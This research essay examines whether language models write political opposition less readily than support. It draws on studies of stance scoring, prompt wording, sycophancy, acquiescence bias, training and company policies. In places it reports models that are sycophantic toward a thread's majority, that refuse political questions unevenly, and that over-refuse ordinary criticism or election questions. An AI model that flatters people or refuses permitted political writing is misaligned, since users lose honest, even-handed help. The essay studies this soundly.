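A program that detects refusals can also be biased by which candidate an answer is about. Potter and colleagues found this bias in theirs, so they masked both names, but an answer about a border wall is recognisably about Trump even without his name. Any remaining bias would have inflated the number of refusals counted for Trump. That might explain part of the 5-point difference on the positive questions, where the models seemed to refuse more often for Trump, but not the 19-point difference on the negative questions, where they refused more often for Biden.

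Their word-list measure of tone is weaker, because words such as "crime" and "war" can lower an answer's score whether it blames the candidate for them or credits him with reducing them. The tone scores are therefore better for comparing the two men on the same topics than for comparing praise with criticism, which naturally use different words.

A scoring model may also return no usable label. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) told several older models to answer "favor" or "against" for tweets about political targets. A Llama model gave neither answer for 61% of 20,914 tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders, compared with 0.04% for a GPT model. Dropping unlabeled texts raises the same problem as dropping refusals, because it removes the most strongly opposed texts if the scorer mostly fails to label harsh language.

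### One position, several prompts

Even a perfect scorer would measure only the response to one particular wording. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested the effect of wording by asking about the same politicians' posts in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions about whether the model agreed with the post, supported it, was aligned with it and so on. Of the other two, one asked the model to write a reply to the post and one asked for a comment quoting it.

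For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched in 1,460 of 2,000 cases. The multiple-choice answer, the reply and the quoting comment all took the same stance in only 48.9% of these more stable cases, or 36% of the original 2,000.

Two annotators went through 90 answers from 30 disagreements and found only three that the scorer had mislabeled. Outright reversals were not the main reason for the disagreements. In 22 cases, the answer took a side weakly or with qualifications. Ten answers missed the post's main point, nine said there was too little context, and five refused, all in reply to multiple-choice questions. People accepted 31 of the scorer's 35 labels for replies and 28 of its 35 for quoting comments. With so few texts, its true accuracy on the quoting comments could be between about 64% and 90%.

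In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found more stability. They asked nine models 24 political questions, then asked again with an argument for the other side, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and, where it made sense, in another language. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. A brief opposing argument changed it in 45. Mistral 7B shifted on 19 of the 24 issues and Grok 3 mini on five.

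The two studies differ partly because Alali and colleagues asked for a verdict each time, while the other study compared verdicts with free text. Changing the type of task seems to matter more than changing a few words. This is another reason not to expect a model's behaviour as a Reddit user to match its essays.

Instability across wordings is less of a threat to the measured gap than it looks, though. If some wordings happen to favour support and others opposition, averaging over many of them cancels most of the effect. Averaging does not remove a slant that all the wordings share. IssueBench used many templates but only one positive phrase and one negative phrase for each issue, and the Swedish study used the same pair, "is a good idea" and "is a bad idea", throughout. Using many templates protects against odd effects of asking for a poem or a speech, but not against a slant in the phrase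 that names the side.

### When the neutral prompt leans

Chalkidis measured a shared slant of this kind. The study compared IssueBench-style templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written in the style of real users, on the same six topics. For prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's texts were 0.48 points from the middle of a −2 to +2 scale with the templates and 0.07 points with the model-written prompts.

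The main cause was the phrase that named the topic. For climate change it was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that a response is needed, and for the war in Ukraine it was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". These were the least suggestive phrases available that fit every template grammatically. People who labelled a sample of the prompts also agreed much less with the intended side for the templates (0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than for the model-written prompts (0.97).

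The writing requests show how this affects the two measures of the gap. Positive scores here are for the side that GPT 5.4 mini argued more strongly, which was urgency on climate change and openness on immigration.

| Topic and prompts | Stronger side requested | Neutral | Weaker side requested | Gap from zero | Gap from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, templates | +1.98 | +1.56 | −0.73 | +1.25 | −1.87 |
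| Climate, model-written | +1.98 | +0.06 | −1.00 | +0.98 | +0.86 |
| Immigration, templates | +1.84 | +0.46 | −0.54 | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Immigration, model-written | +1.82 | 0.00 | −0.85 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

The gap from zero changes by about 0.3 between the two kinds of prompt and never changes sign. On climate change, the gap from baseline is −1.87 with the templates, so the request for the weaker side appears to have by far the larger effect. With the model-written prompts the gap is +0.86, and the other request appears to have by far the larger effect. Nearly all of this change comes from the neutral prompt, because its score counts twice. The gap from baseline is therefore worth reporting only after people have checked that the neutral prompt reads as neutral.

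Ambiguous templates can also create a gap between the sides. One IssueBench template asks for a reply to an article about the issue without saying what the reply should argue. A model asked to "reply to an article about Alder being bad" could reasonably defend Alder. When the templates contained the phrase for a pro-Israel text, GPT 5.4 mini averaged only 0.06 toward that side, compared with 1.02 for the model-written prompts. The pro-Palestinian texts averaged above 1.6 with both. Both sides used the same templates, so ambiguity alone can't explain the difference. The model probably falls back on its default stance when a request leaves the angle open, so a vague template weakens only the side the model already favours less.

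### Denying, asserting the opposite and arguing against

Opposition also has several meanings that support doesn't have, and prompts often switch between them. Denying that Alder would be a good governor leaves open that Alder would be an average one. Saying that Alder would be a bad governor goes further. Arguing against Alder's election requires reasons, and the writer might concede that Alder is competent but object to the tax plan. An instruction not to support Alder requires even less than a denial, since a neutral post would satisfy it.

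The mirror image of "write a post in favour of Alder" is "write a post against Alder". If a researcher uses a weaker opposing prompt, the model can do exactly what it asks and still seem reluctant to oppose Alder. If the opposing prompt asserts that Alder would be a disaster while the supporting one says Alder would be decent, the model will seem more willing to oppose Alder than it is.

Published tests mix these forms. Faulborn and colleagues used the statement that it is good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Their reversed version said that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people. A person could reject both, perhaps because "crucial" is too strong. The pair works well enough for their purpose, which was to see whether a model would agree with both sides, but it would be a poor test of whether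 a model denies a claim as readily as it affirms one.

When Alali and colleagues reversed their questions, the models' stance changed in 27 of 216 cases. This is the closest thing here to a measure of how models handle negation, but some of the paired questions weren't opposites. One pair asks whether Russia was "justified" or "unjustified" in starting its campaign in Ukraine, which is a true reversal. Another asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land, and then whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. The 27 changes therefore combine trouble with negation, a tendency to say yes, and pairs that weren't opposites. GPT-4o and DeepSeek didn't change stance in any case, so reversing a question doesn't necessarily confuse a model, even one from 2024.

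Negation may cause more trouble for scorers. In Li and colleagues' Chinese conversations, all five systems did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's macro F1 fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, and Qwen's from 60.8% to 48.6%. The researchers suggest that negations and conditions in the claims could be responsible, though they didn't test this separately. For example, a text that attacks Alder is *in favour* of the claim "Alder should not be governor", so a scorer has to reverse the text's stance on Alder to label it correctly. Using the candidate's name as the target avoids this problem.

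### A test that separates the causes

A better experiment would test every combination of candidate, request and setting. Two candidates, three requests (supporting, neutral and opposing) and two settings (a thread friendly to the candidate and a hostile one) make 12 combinations. The invented results below, for Alder alone, show why both settings are necessary.

| Setting | Supporting | Neutral | Opposing | Gap from zero | Gap from baseline |
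|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly to Alder | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Hostile to Alder | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Average | +0.45 | 0.00 | −0.35 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A researcher who used only the friendly thread, as in the Reddit experiment, would report a gap of +0.40 from zero. The thread accounts for +0.30 of that, and the other +0.10 is the reluctance to oppose that remains when the settings are balanced. Repeating the test for Birch would show whether that +0.10 is specific to Alder.

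Invented candidates make the threads easy to match. The researcher can write 20 threads in which Alder's supporters criticise Birch, then swap the names to get 20 in which Birch's supporters criticise Alder. Everything else stays the same, including the candidates' records. A second round with real politicians would show how much their reputations add, but the threads would no longer match exactly.

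Each request needs about ten wordings, each in three versions that differ only in the words that name the side, such as "write a comment supporting Alder", "write a comment opposing Alder" and "write a comment about Alder". The phrase that names the side should vary across the ten wordings. Before the experiment starts, people who don't know the intended side should read the prompts and say which side, if any, each one asks for. Any neutral prompt in which they often see a side needs rewriting.

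One reply for each pairing of thread and wording gives 200 replies per combination, or 2,400 per model, about a tenth as many as each model wrote for the Swedish study. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the average gap would be around 0.03. Replies to the same thread resemble each other, so the real error would be larger, and the analysis should treat threads and wordings as the units that vary. Running the test once with direct requests and once with invented user histories would show how much the impersonation contributes. The histories also need ten versions per side, matched in length and strength, and each pair should answer the same earlier comment.

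Two models from different developers could label every reply, given the thread but not the request. People should then label 50 replies from each combination, 600 in all, with the names masked and the order shuffled. That gives 200 replies for each type of request, enough to estimate a scorer's accuracy to within about 4 points. The researchers should report accuracy separately for supporting and opposing requests, because a single F1 score would hide a difference between the two, which is the error that matters here.

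For each combination, the results table should count refusals, balanced comments and comments that change the subject in separate columns. It should also give the average stance twice, once with refusals scored as 0 and once using only the pairs of thread and wording for which the model answered both the supporting and the opposing request.

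## Why might a model agree more readily than it objects?

The most likely reason GPT-4 made a weak opponent on Reddit is that most people in the thread already backed the candidate. The researchers also suggested that objecting takes more work than agreeing, but this explanation fits less well because their prompt had already supplied the objections. A third possibility is that models may copy human habits of treating support and opposition differently. However, some of those habits would make opposition stronger, and tests have not found that models consistently copy any of them.

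### Agreeing with whom?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In the Reddit experiment, the person who wrote the prompt asked the model to play an opponent of the candidate, so it could please that person by opposing the candidate. The people in the thread would have preferred praise. Cirulli and colleagues write that GPT-4 "tends to agree with the user", but only agreement with the people in the thread would have weakened its opposition.

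A direct writing request has no thread for the model to agree or disagree with. Someone who asks for an essay on a wealth tax is pleased when the model argues the side they requested, whether for or against. Sycophancy toward the person asking therefore predicts high compliance in both directions. The studies of direct requests found roughly this, although sycophancy doesn't explain why opposition did slightly better.

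If a thread makes the model more likely to take the thread's side, the model should readily oppose a candidate in a thread that already does, and longer threads should have a stronger effect. The Reddit evidence is mixed. Longer prompts produced slightly more favourable comments, but GPT-4 rarely wrote opposing comments when the opening post was hostile.

The tone of the comments may help to explain that last result. Posts with a negative tone tended to get negative replies, especially in r/The_Donald. This link was stronger than the one between the post's stance and the reply's, so GPT-4 apparently picked up tone more readily than stance. In a fan forum, an angry post is often angry on the candidate's behalf, so a model that replies in the same angry tone can end up supporting the candidate.

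### When most of the people quoted take one side

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, tested how far the balance of opinion in a prompt determines the side a model takes. They gave seven models ten short statements on a political topic, each from an invented person and split between left and right in five ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, and asked for a news article. They told each model that it was a journalist who could take any position and did not have to be neutral, but who had to quote at least one of the statements and could not distort what it quoted. Across 31 topics, this produced 10,850 articles, which GPT-4o labelled as left, neutral or right.

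The researchers compared how often a model's articles leaned left when the left was in the minority with how often they leaned right when the right was in the minority. The difference would be zero for a model that followed both majorities equally. It was 25 percentage points for a DeepSeek model, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 7 and 6 for two Mistral models, though the last result was borderline. These four followed a left-leaning majority more readily than a right-leaning one, which Yoo and Shin call "selective compliance". The other three models, including GPT-4o, showed no clear difference.

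If GPT-4 Turbo had behaved like the DeepSeek model, r/The_Donald should have had less influence on it than r/HillaryClinton. The user averages fit this, since the simulated opponents in r/The_Donald moved further toward opposition. But GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4 Turbo in the news study, scored −1. When it had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement, it picked the left-leaning one 98% of the time, yet in the news task it held on to a left-leaning minority no more than a right-leaning one. A model can thus have a strong preference and still follow a majority on either side, which would fit the broadly similar results in the two forums.

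This is indirect evidence about conformity, because an article that draws on ten people's opinions should reflect what most of them think. The study also didn't include a baseline of articles written without statements, so it can't show how far a majority moved a model from its default position. It compared left with right rather than support for a candidate with opposition.

Although told not to distort the quotations, each of the seven models reversed the speaker's side in 33% to 38% of those it used. Each also reversed more of the explicit statements than of the implied ones. If a model can get a speaker's side wrong with that person's own words in the prompt, some of the missing opposition on Reddit may come from failing to keep to the role rather than from reluctance to dissent.

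However, such mistakes create a gap only if they mostly go in one direction. In GPT-4o's articles, 52% of the reversals turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one, so the two directions nearly balanced. In the DeepSeek model's articles, the figure was 67%. The labels were checked only against two people's readings of 150 articles on immigration, all written by one model.

### Is an objection harder to write?

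As their other explanation, Cirulli and colleagues speculate that agreeing with a statement may be easy for a model, while disagreeing usually requires it to come up with a contrary opinion, which may be harder. They suggest that something similar could explain the effect of longer prompts.

A standard language model does about the same amount of calculation for each word whether it is agreeing or objecting, so objecting can't take it more effort in the human sense. But a good objection may need more words, or some planning before the first word, and GPT-4 Turbo didn't have the separate reasoning stage that many newer models can use to plan. It wrote longer sentences as an opponent, which fits the idea that objections need more words.

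The main problem with the conjecture is that GPT-4 did not have to invent its objections. The comment that introduced the anti-Clinton user already contained several, and the model only had to apply one of them to the thread's subject. GPT-4 Turbo also came up with its own objections in its answers on the harms of Biden's and Trump's policies.

When asked directly to write an essay on why a proposal is bad, models usually complied, and they did so more reliably than when asked for an essay in favour. An essay against a proposal needs several objections, so this result also counts against the idea that models find objections hard to produce.

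A weaker version of this explanation is still possible, in which difficulty matters only when an easier reply would also fit the prompt. A model asked for an essay against a wealth tax has to object to the tax, but a model playing a Trump critic can thank someone for posting a link and still be in character. If models tend to give the easier reply whenever the prompt allows it, they could write excellent attacks when asked for them but few on Reddit.

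Moving the critic to a thread hostile to the candidate would not show whether a model objects less readily because it goes along with the thread or because objections are harder to write. A critic there agrees with the other commenters and can repeat their points, so both explanations predict more opposition. Other changes to the Reddit experiment would better distinguish between the two explanations.

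| Change to the experiment | If the thread pulls the model | If objections are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Use a thread hostile to the candidate | Opposition rises | Opposition rises |
| Give supporters and opponents three ready-made points each on the thread's topic | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Let the model plan its reply before writing | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Ask for an upvote or a downvote instead of a comment | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

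Supplying the points is the best of these tests because the model still has to write a comment. A vote needs no argument, but it is a different task, and models often take a different stance when choosing from a list than when writing freely. The points would have to be equally strong on both sides and specific to each thread. General complaints about a candidate would add little, since the original prompt already contained some.

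### People who think in terms of whom they oppose

Psychologists have found that people also treat support and opposition differently, but the best-known result on candidates is in the opposite direction from the Reddit experiment's. In 2005, George Bizer and Richard Petty published three studies of how people describe their own preferences. In the first, according to ScienceBlog's *Opposition to a politician creates stronger opinions* (2005), participants read newspaper articles about a conservative and a liberal candidate and then indicated whether they supported or opposed one of them. They then read an article arguing against the candidate they preferred. Those who had stated their preference as opposition to one candidate changed their attitudes less than those who had stated it as support for the other.

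Suppose two voters both prefer Alder to Birch. A researcher asks the first about Alder, and she says she supports him. The researcher asks the second about Birch, and he says he opposes her. The voters have the same preference, but the second has expressed his as opposition to Birch. According to Bizer and Petty, a scandal about Alder should weaken the second voter's preference less.

Žeželj, Škorić and colleagues (2007), in *Valence Framing of Political Preferences and Resistance to Persuasion*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Belgrade and two invented candidates for municipal president. After reading that their preferred candidate had been under investigation for corruption, students who had expressed support for that candidate moved by an average of 3.61 points on an 11-point scale, while those who had expressed opposition to the other candidate moved by 1.26.

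The difference is large, but it may simply reflect which candidate the students rated. They rated "the respective candidate" before and after the scandal. If that means the candidate named in the question, the opponents read an attack on one candidate and then rated the other, so we would expect their ratings to move less. ScienceBlog's account of the original study avoids this problem by describing the result in terms of attitudes toward the favoured candidate.

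Union College's *How the negative trumps the positive in politics* describes later work by Bizer, in which people who framed their opinions as opposition were more certain of them when the candidates were running for a local board, but not when the board was distant. The effect was stronger among people who were able and motivated to think about their opinions, so carelessness is unlikely to be the cause.

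If a model copied this human pattern, a simulated user introduced by an attack on Trump should resist agreeing with r/The_Donald at least as well as one introduced by praise of Clinton. The Trump opponents GPT-4 simulated mostly wrote neutral or supportive comments, though the experiment had no pro-Clinton user in that forum for comparison.

The human studies recorded how far a private rating moved after one article, not how often people spoke up in front of a crowd that disagreed with them. A real Trump critic could read r/The_Donald for a year without softening their view and still never post an objection. The 2005 result therefore makes it harder to attribute models' weak opposition to imitation of human attitudes, but it leaves open whether models imitate people who disagree and stay silent.

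### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Surveys show another human asymmetry, which can make opposition look weaker. In an experiment published in 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 75% said it should not allow the speeches, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Opposition was 21 points lower when people had to endorse the word "forbid", even though the practical result would be the same.

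Later replications with other topics gave mixed results, but a meta-analysis found the effect across the whole set. Rugg's original question has replicated particularly well. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report that it gave the same effect in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages. They contrast this with their own experiment, where adding the word "freedom" to a question about a speech against religion raised approval in the United States and only four of ten other countries. In such a case, a model trained on text from all over the world would have no single human pattern to copy.

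One explanation of Rugg's result is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people hesitate to endorse it. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which draws on four experiments with 1,008 German adults, also proposes that indifferent people answer "no" to both questions because they endorse neither forbidding nor allowing. They therefore count as opponents of the speeches when asked about allowing them and as defenders when asked about forbidding them.

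Holleman and colleagues looked for similar effects in a real election. They varied the wording of 16 statements in an online voting advice tool that more than 31,000 people used before the 2014 local elections in Utrecht. Some users read that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" the city centre, while others read that they should be "banned from" it. Overall, users disagreed with the negative versions more than they agreed with the positive ones, so their answers looked more favourable to the subject of a statement when it was worded negatively. This happened even when the only change was the word "not", and mostly among users with less education and less interest in politics.

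Earlier surveys found the same pattern with other pairs of words, including "good" and "bad". In both IssueBench and the Swedish election study, models argued that a proposal was "a bad idea" more readily than that it was a good one, the opposite of what we would expect if they had copied the pattern. But writing an essay on request is very different from answering a survey, so a fairer test is to ask models survey questions.

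### The same questions put to models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models this way, using questions from Pew Research surveys. They wrote a second version of 40 of the questions with the word "forbid" and asked each model every question 50 times. The first column of results below is the percentage of "no" answers to the original question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" version. Rugg's respondents would score +21.

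The second column comes from 176 other questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers reworded each question to suggest one of the answers, using phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". The column shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the suggested answer. Figures in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | "Forbid" test | Suggested answer |
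|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −60 | +2 |
| Llama 2 13B | −55 | −12 |
| Llama 2 70B | −42 | +7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | (−7) | (+1) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | (−7) | (+2) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | (+4) | +11 |
| Solar 70B | (+7) | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25 | +6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | (+9) | +6 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly showed the human effect on the "forbid" questions, at about the size Rugg found. The three base models, which only continue text, showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. That probably has little to do with forbidding, because "yes" was always the first option, and a model that always picked the first option would score −100. Also, not all the question pairs were true opposites. In one pair, the original question is about advertisers using facial recognition on the public, and the "forbid" version is about employers using it to track attendance.

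The second column looks more like human agreeableness, since six of the nine models moved toward the suggested answer. But for three of those six, typos or scrambled letters, which shouldn't matter, could change the answers more than the suggestion did. These errors moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 12 to 29 points. The researchers also tried GPT-4, but could rarely get it to choose one of the options.

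In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) ran a larger test on newer models. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims, and in surveys of people the effect is around 10%. Braun objected that a "yes" to phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" can be ambiguous, so the test also used plainer wordings. For example, a neutral question asked whether a contract clause was valid or void, and other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table shows how often each model rejected the statement, out of 3,394 English questions.

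| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts don't support this for the question "Do you disagree?", where a "yes" rejects the statement. All five models answered "yes" to that question more often than they rejected the statement under the neutral wording. Braun compares the "no" answers with the neutral answers that rejected the statement, but a "no" to this question accepts it.

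The two opposite questions can also be compared directly, without the neutral wording. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers would be "yes". The actual share was 60% to 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. By this measure, the four lean toward agreeing however the question is worded, much as people do.

The same models therefore seem to lean toward disagreeing when the neutral question is the baseline, and toward agreeing when the reversed question is. The neutral question may be the weaker baseline because it always listed the accepting answer first, so a habit of picking the first option would have made the models seem more accepting than they were. The results may also be specific to the material. All the texts were legal and had right or wrong answers, and Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

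*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards answering "yes" and others towards "no". If models simply inherited acquiescence from human writing, they should all lean the same way. Inherited acquiescence explains the Reddit result particularly poorly, because GPT-4o, the model in Braun's test most closely related to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the two opposite questions with almost equal numbers of "yes" and "no".

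## What do training and company rules contribute?

Training after the base stage can change how a model treats two candidates relative to each other, but experiments so far don't show that it makes models reluctant to oppose candidates in general. The companies' published rules don't explain such a reluctance well either, because today's rules on campaign writing apply equally to text for and against a candidate. The rules that single out criticism concern abuse and falsehood, which an honest critic of Alder can avoid.

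### How a slight preference can become a habit

If the people who write the example responses for instruction tuning seldom attack anyone, the model has few attacks to learn from.

People, or another model, then compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer adjusts the assistant to write the kind of response that gets picked. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*, for example, mentions a global network of raters who help train and test Gemini. If raters like courtesy, they will tend to pick a mild remark about a politician over a blunt attack.

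This step can exaggerate a small preference. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, and in the ideal case the result follows a simple rule:

change in log-odds = difference in reward / strength of the penalty

In an invented example, a model posing as a critic of Alder opposes Alder in half of its comments and is noncommittal in the other half. Raters prefer the noncommittal comment 60% of the time, so its reward is higher by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. With a penalty strength of 0.2, training lowers the log-odds of opposition by 2.0, and only 12% of the comments still oppose Alder. Real training only approximates this rule, but a preference that raters barely notice could have a large effect.

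The same raters would probably mark down a noncommittal reply to "write a speech against Alder", because it fails the task. Training on ratings could therefore weaken opposition in a role like the one on Reddit and strengthen it when a user asks for it directly. This explanation fits the results of both kinds of study, although none of the studies tested it.

Safety training could also affect criticism more than praise, because praise rarely resembles anything this training discourages. Developers have to rely on examples to train a model to decline harassment and defamation, and the model may generalise too far from them. It might then refuse to write an ordinary accusation against a politician, or add that the politician denies it.

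Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that the company rewards Claude during training for treating political viewpoints equally, and also instructs it to do so in the system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation on Claude.ai. Such an instruction might lead a model to mention Alder's merits in a post against Alder, but it should also lead the model to mention Alder's faults in a post for Alder. It would create a gap only if the model followed it more closely in one kind of post than in the other. Researchers who access Claude another way don't get this system prompt, so their results may differ from what Claude.ai users see.

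### Three models before and after tuning

Potter and colleagues put their questions about Biden's and Trump's policies to three base models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B) and compared the answers with those of the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how much more positive in tone the answers about Biden were than those about Trump.

| Question | Base models | Tuned models | Increase |
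|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| Positive | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.089 |
| Negative | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.105 |

The base models described the harms of Trump's and Biden's policies in almost the same tone, while the tuned models were clearly gentler about Biden's. In simulated votes, the base version of Mixtral chose Biden 47 times out of 100 and the base version of Llama chose him 85 times, but their tuned versions always chose him. Qwen always chose him before and after tuning. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was first on the list, so they may be weak evidence of its preferences.

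Measured from zero, Biden's gap minus Trump's was 0.082 in the base models and 0.276 in the tuned ones, so tuning more than tripled the difference. These figures are the sums of the positive and negative rows, because each row gives Biden's score minus Trump's, and each man's gap is his positive score plus his negative score. Measured from the neutral questions, the difference went from −0.172 to −0.092, so by that measure tuning made the two men's gaps more alike.

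Neither calculation gives the size of either candidate's gap, because the comparison gives only the differences between them. Suppose the base models' answers to the negative questions averaged −0.100 for Biden and −0.112 for Trump. The table shows three sets of invented scores that would each give the tuned models' difference of 0.117.

| What tuning did | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Made criticism of Trump harsher | −0.100 | −0.217 |
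| Made criticism of Biden softer | +0.017 | −0.100 |
| Made criticism of both softer | +0.117 | 0.000 |

Only the bottom row would suggest a general reluctance to criticise, and the published differences can't tell it apart from the other two.

Refusals may account for part of the increase. The tuned Qwen model refused far more questions about the harms of Biden's policies than about the harms of Trump's, and a polite refusal scores very differently from a list of harms.

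Tuning probably did change how the models treated the two men. The base models' difference between the candidates was 69% of the tuned models' on neutral questions but only 10% on negative ones. Base models also tend to give off-topic answers, which could reduce any difference, but that alone would have reduced all three differences by about the same proportion. Potter and colleagues leave open which step of the training caused the change.

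### Rules for users and rules for models

A usage policy tells people what they may do with a product, and those who break it can lose their accounts. A behaviour document describes how the company wants the model to respond. A model can therefore write something that its user is not allowed to request. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited people from building applications for political campaigning, but researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT account to produce personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

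Behaviour documents are also partly aspirational. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% for following Anthropic's rules.

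Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it is about. One approved example is a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice. The models should not tailor political messages to a particular person or demographic group. If a user asks for a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model should decline and offer an untargeted letter.

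OpenAI's rules mainly limit the scale of users' campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid political campaigning. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, this means producing or distributing campaign messages at scale, for or against a candidate. Users may get help with a speech, talking points or a slogan that a human will deliver, but they may not mass-produce posts, comments or emails. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company will not run political advertisements on its platform, and ChatGPT should be objective by default.

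Anthropic has changed its rules the most. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned users from promoting any candidate, party or issue. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from September 15 the company would forbid only campaign uses that were deceptive, disruptive or aimed at particular voters. Users had complained that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

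The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It doesn't ban campaign writing in general, but it forbids false or misleading information about candidates, invented statements and endorsements, and fake personas. Anthropic now also tests whether Claude helps with legitimate election requests. Its April 2026 test used 300 harmful prompts and 300 legitimate ones, and counted creating campaign content as legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for supporting and opposing requests, but scores this high leave almost no room for a difference in how often the models refused each kind. The responses could still differ in how strongly they argued or how much they hedged.

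Google started from a more cautious position. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported that Gemini was supposed to avoid the question of whom to vote for and send people to Google Search. In March 2025, Gemini still declined questions about elections and political leaders that its rivals answered, according to a TechCrunch test reported in All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025). By September 2026, Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) had announced polling places, registration deadlines and live results in the Gemini app. These features provide information about voting, so they don't show whether Gemini now discusses candidates freely.

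Google wants Gemini to present several points of view on contested subjects unless the user asks for a specific one. For example, if a user asks for a letter about how lower taxes can support communities, Gemini should simply write it. Google's page has no example about a politician.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, now operates as SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no rule on elections or campaigning. It does forbid defamation, deceptive impersonation and forged endorsements. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) was shorter, but it also banned defamation and left out elections.

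### Which rules treat attack and praise differently?

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* bar the model from malicious attacks and bullying, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids users from insulting others. The table shows whether these and other rules limit praise, criticism or both.

| Rule | Applies to | Limits praise? | Limits criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no campaign messages at scale | Users | Yes | Yes |
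| OpenAI: no targeted political persuasion | Model | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: no gratuitous negativity toward individuals unless explicitly instructed | Model | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: no false or misleading information about candidates | Users | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: no shaming or humiliating individuals | Users | No | Yes |
| Google: no malicious attacks on individuals | Model | No | Yes |
| Google: no insulting others | Users | No | Yes |
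| SpaceXSI: no defamation | Users | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2024: no promoting a candidate | Users | Yes | No |

Most of the lopsided rules limit criticism. This is reasonable because a false accusation harms its target, while false praise mainly misleads the audience. When it's unclear whether a damaging claim is true, a model should be more careful with it than with a compliment. That caution could explain why GPT-4o resisted false attacks on world leaders more than false praise. It doesn't explain the Reddit result well, because a critic there could object without making anything up.

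OpenAI's rule on negativity has an exception for explicit instructions, which may matter more than the rule. A direct request to write against Alder is an explicit instruction, so the rule allows it. A role that supplies only one past comment and asks for the next is less explicit, and a model trained on the rule might hold back criticism. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, after GPT-4 Turbo's release, so the document can't have caused that model's weak opposition, although OpenAI may have trained for something similar earlier.

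The examples in the Model Spec are also less balanced than its rules. Its example of an acceptable persuasive speech supports a candidate, while most of its examples of forbidden targeting stir up opposition to a mayor, a government or a party. Models are supposed to refuse these requests because of the targeting, not the opposition. But if OpenAI trained a model on many examples with this pattern, the model could learn to associate opposition with refusal.

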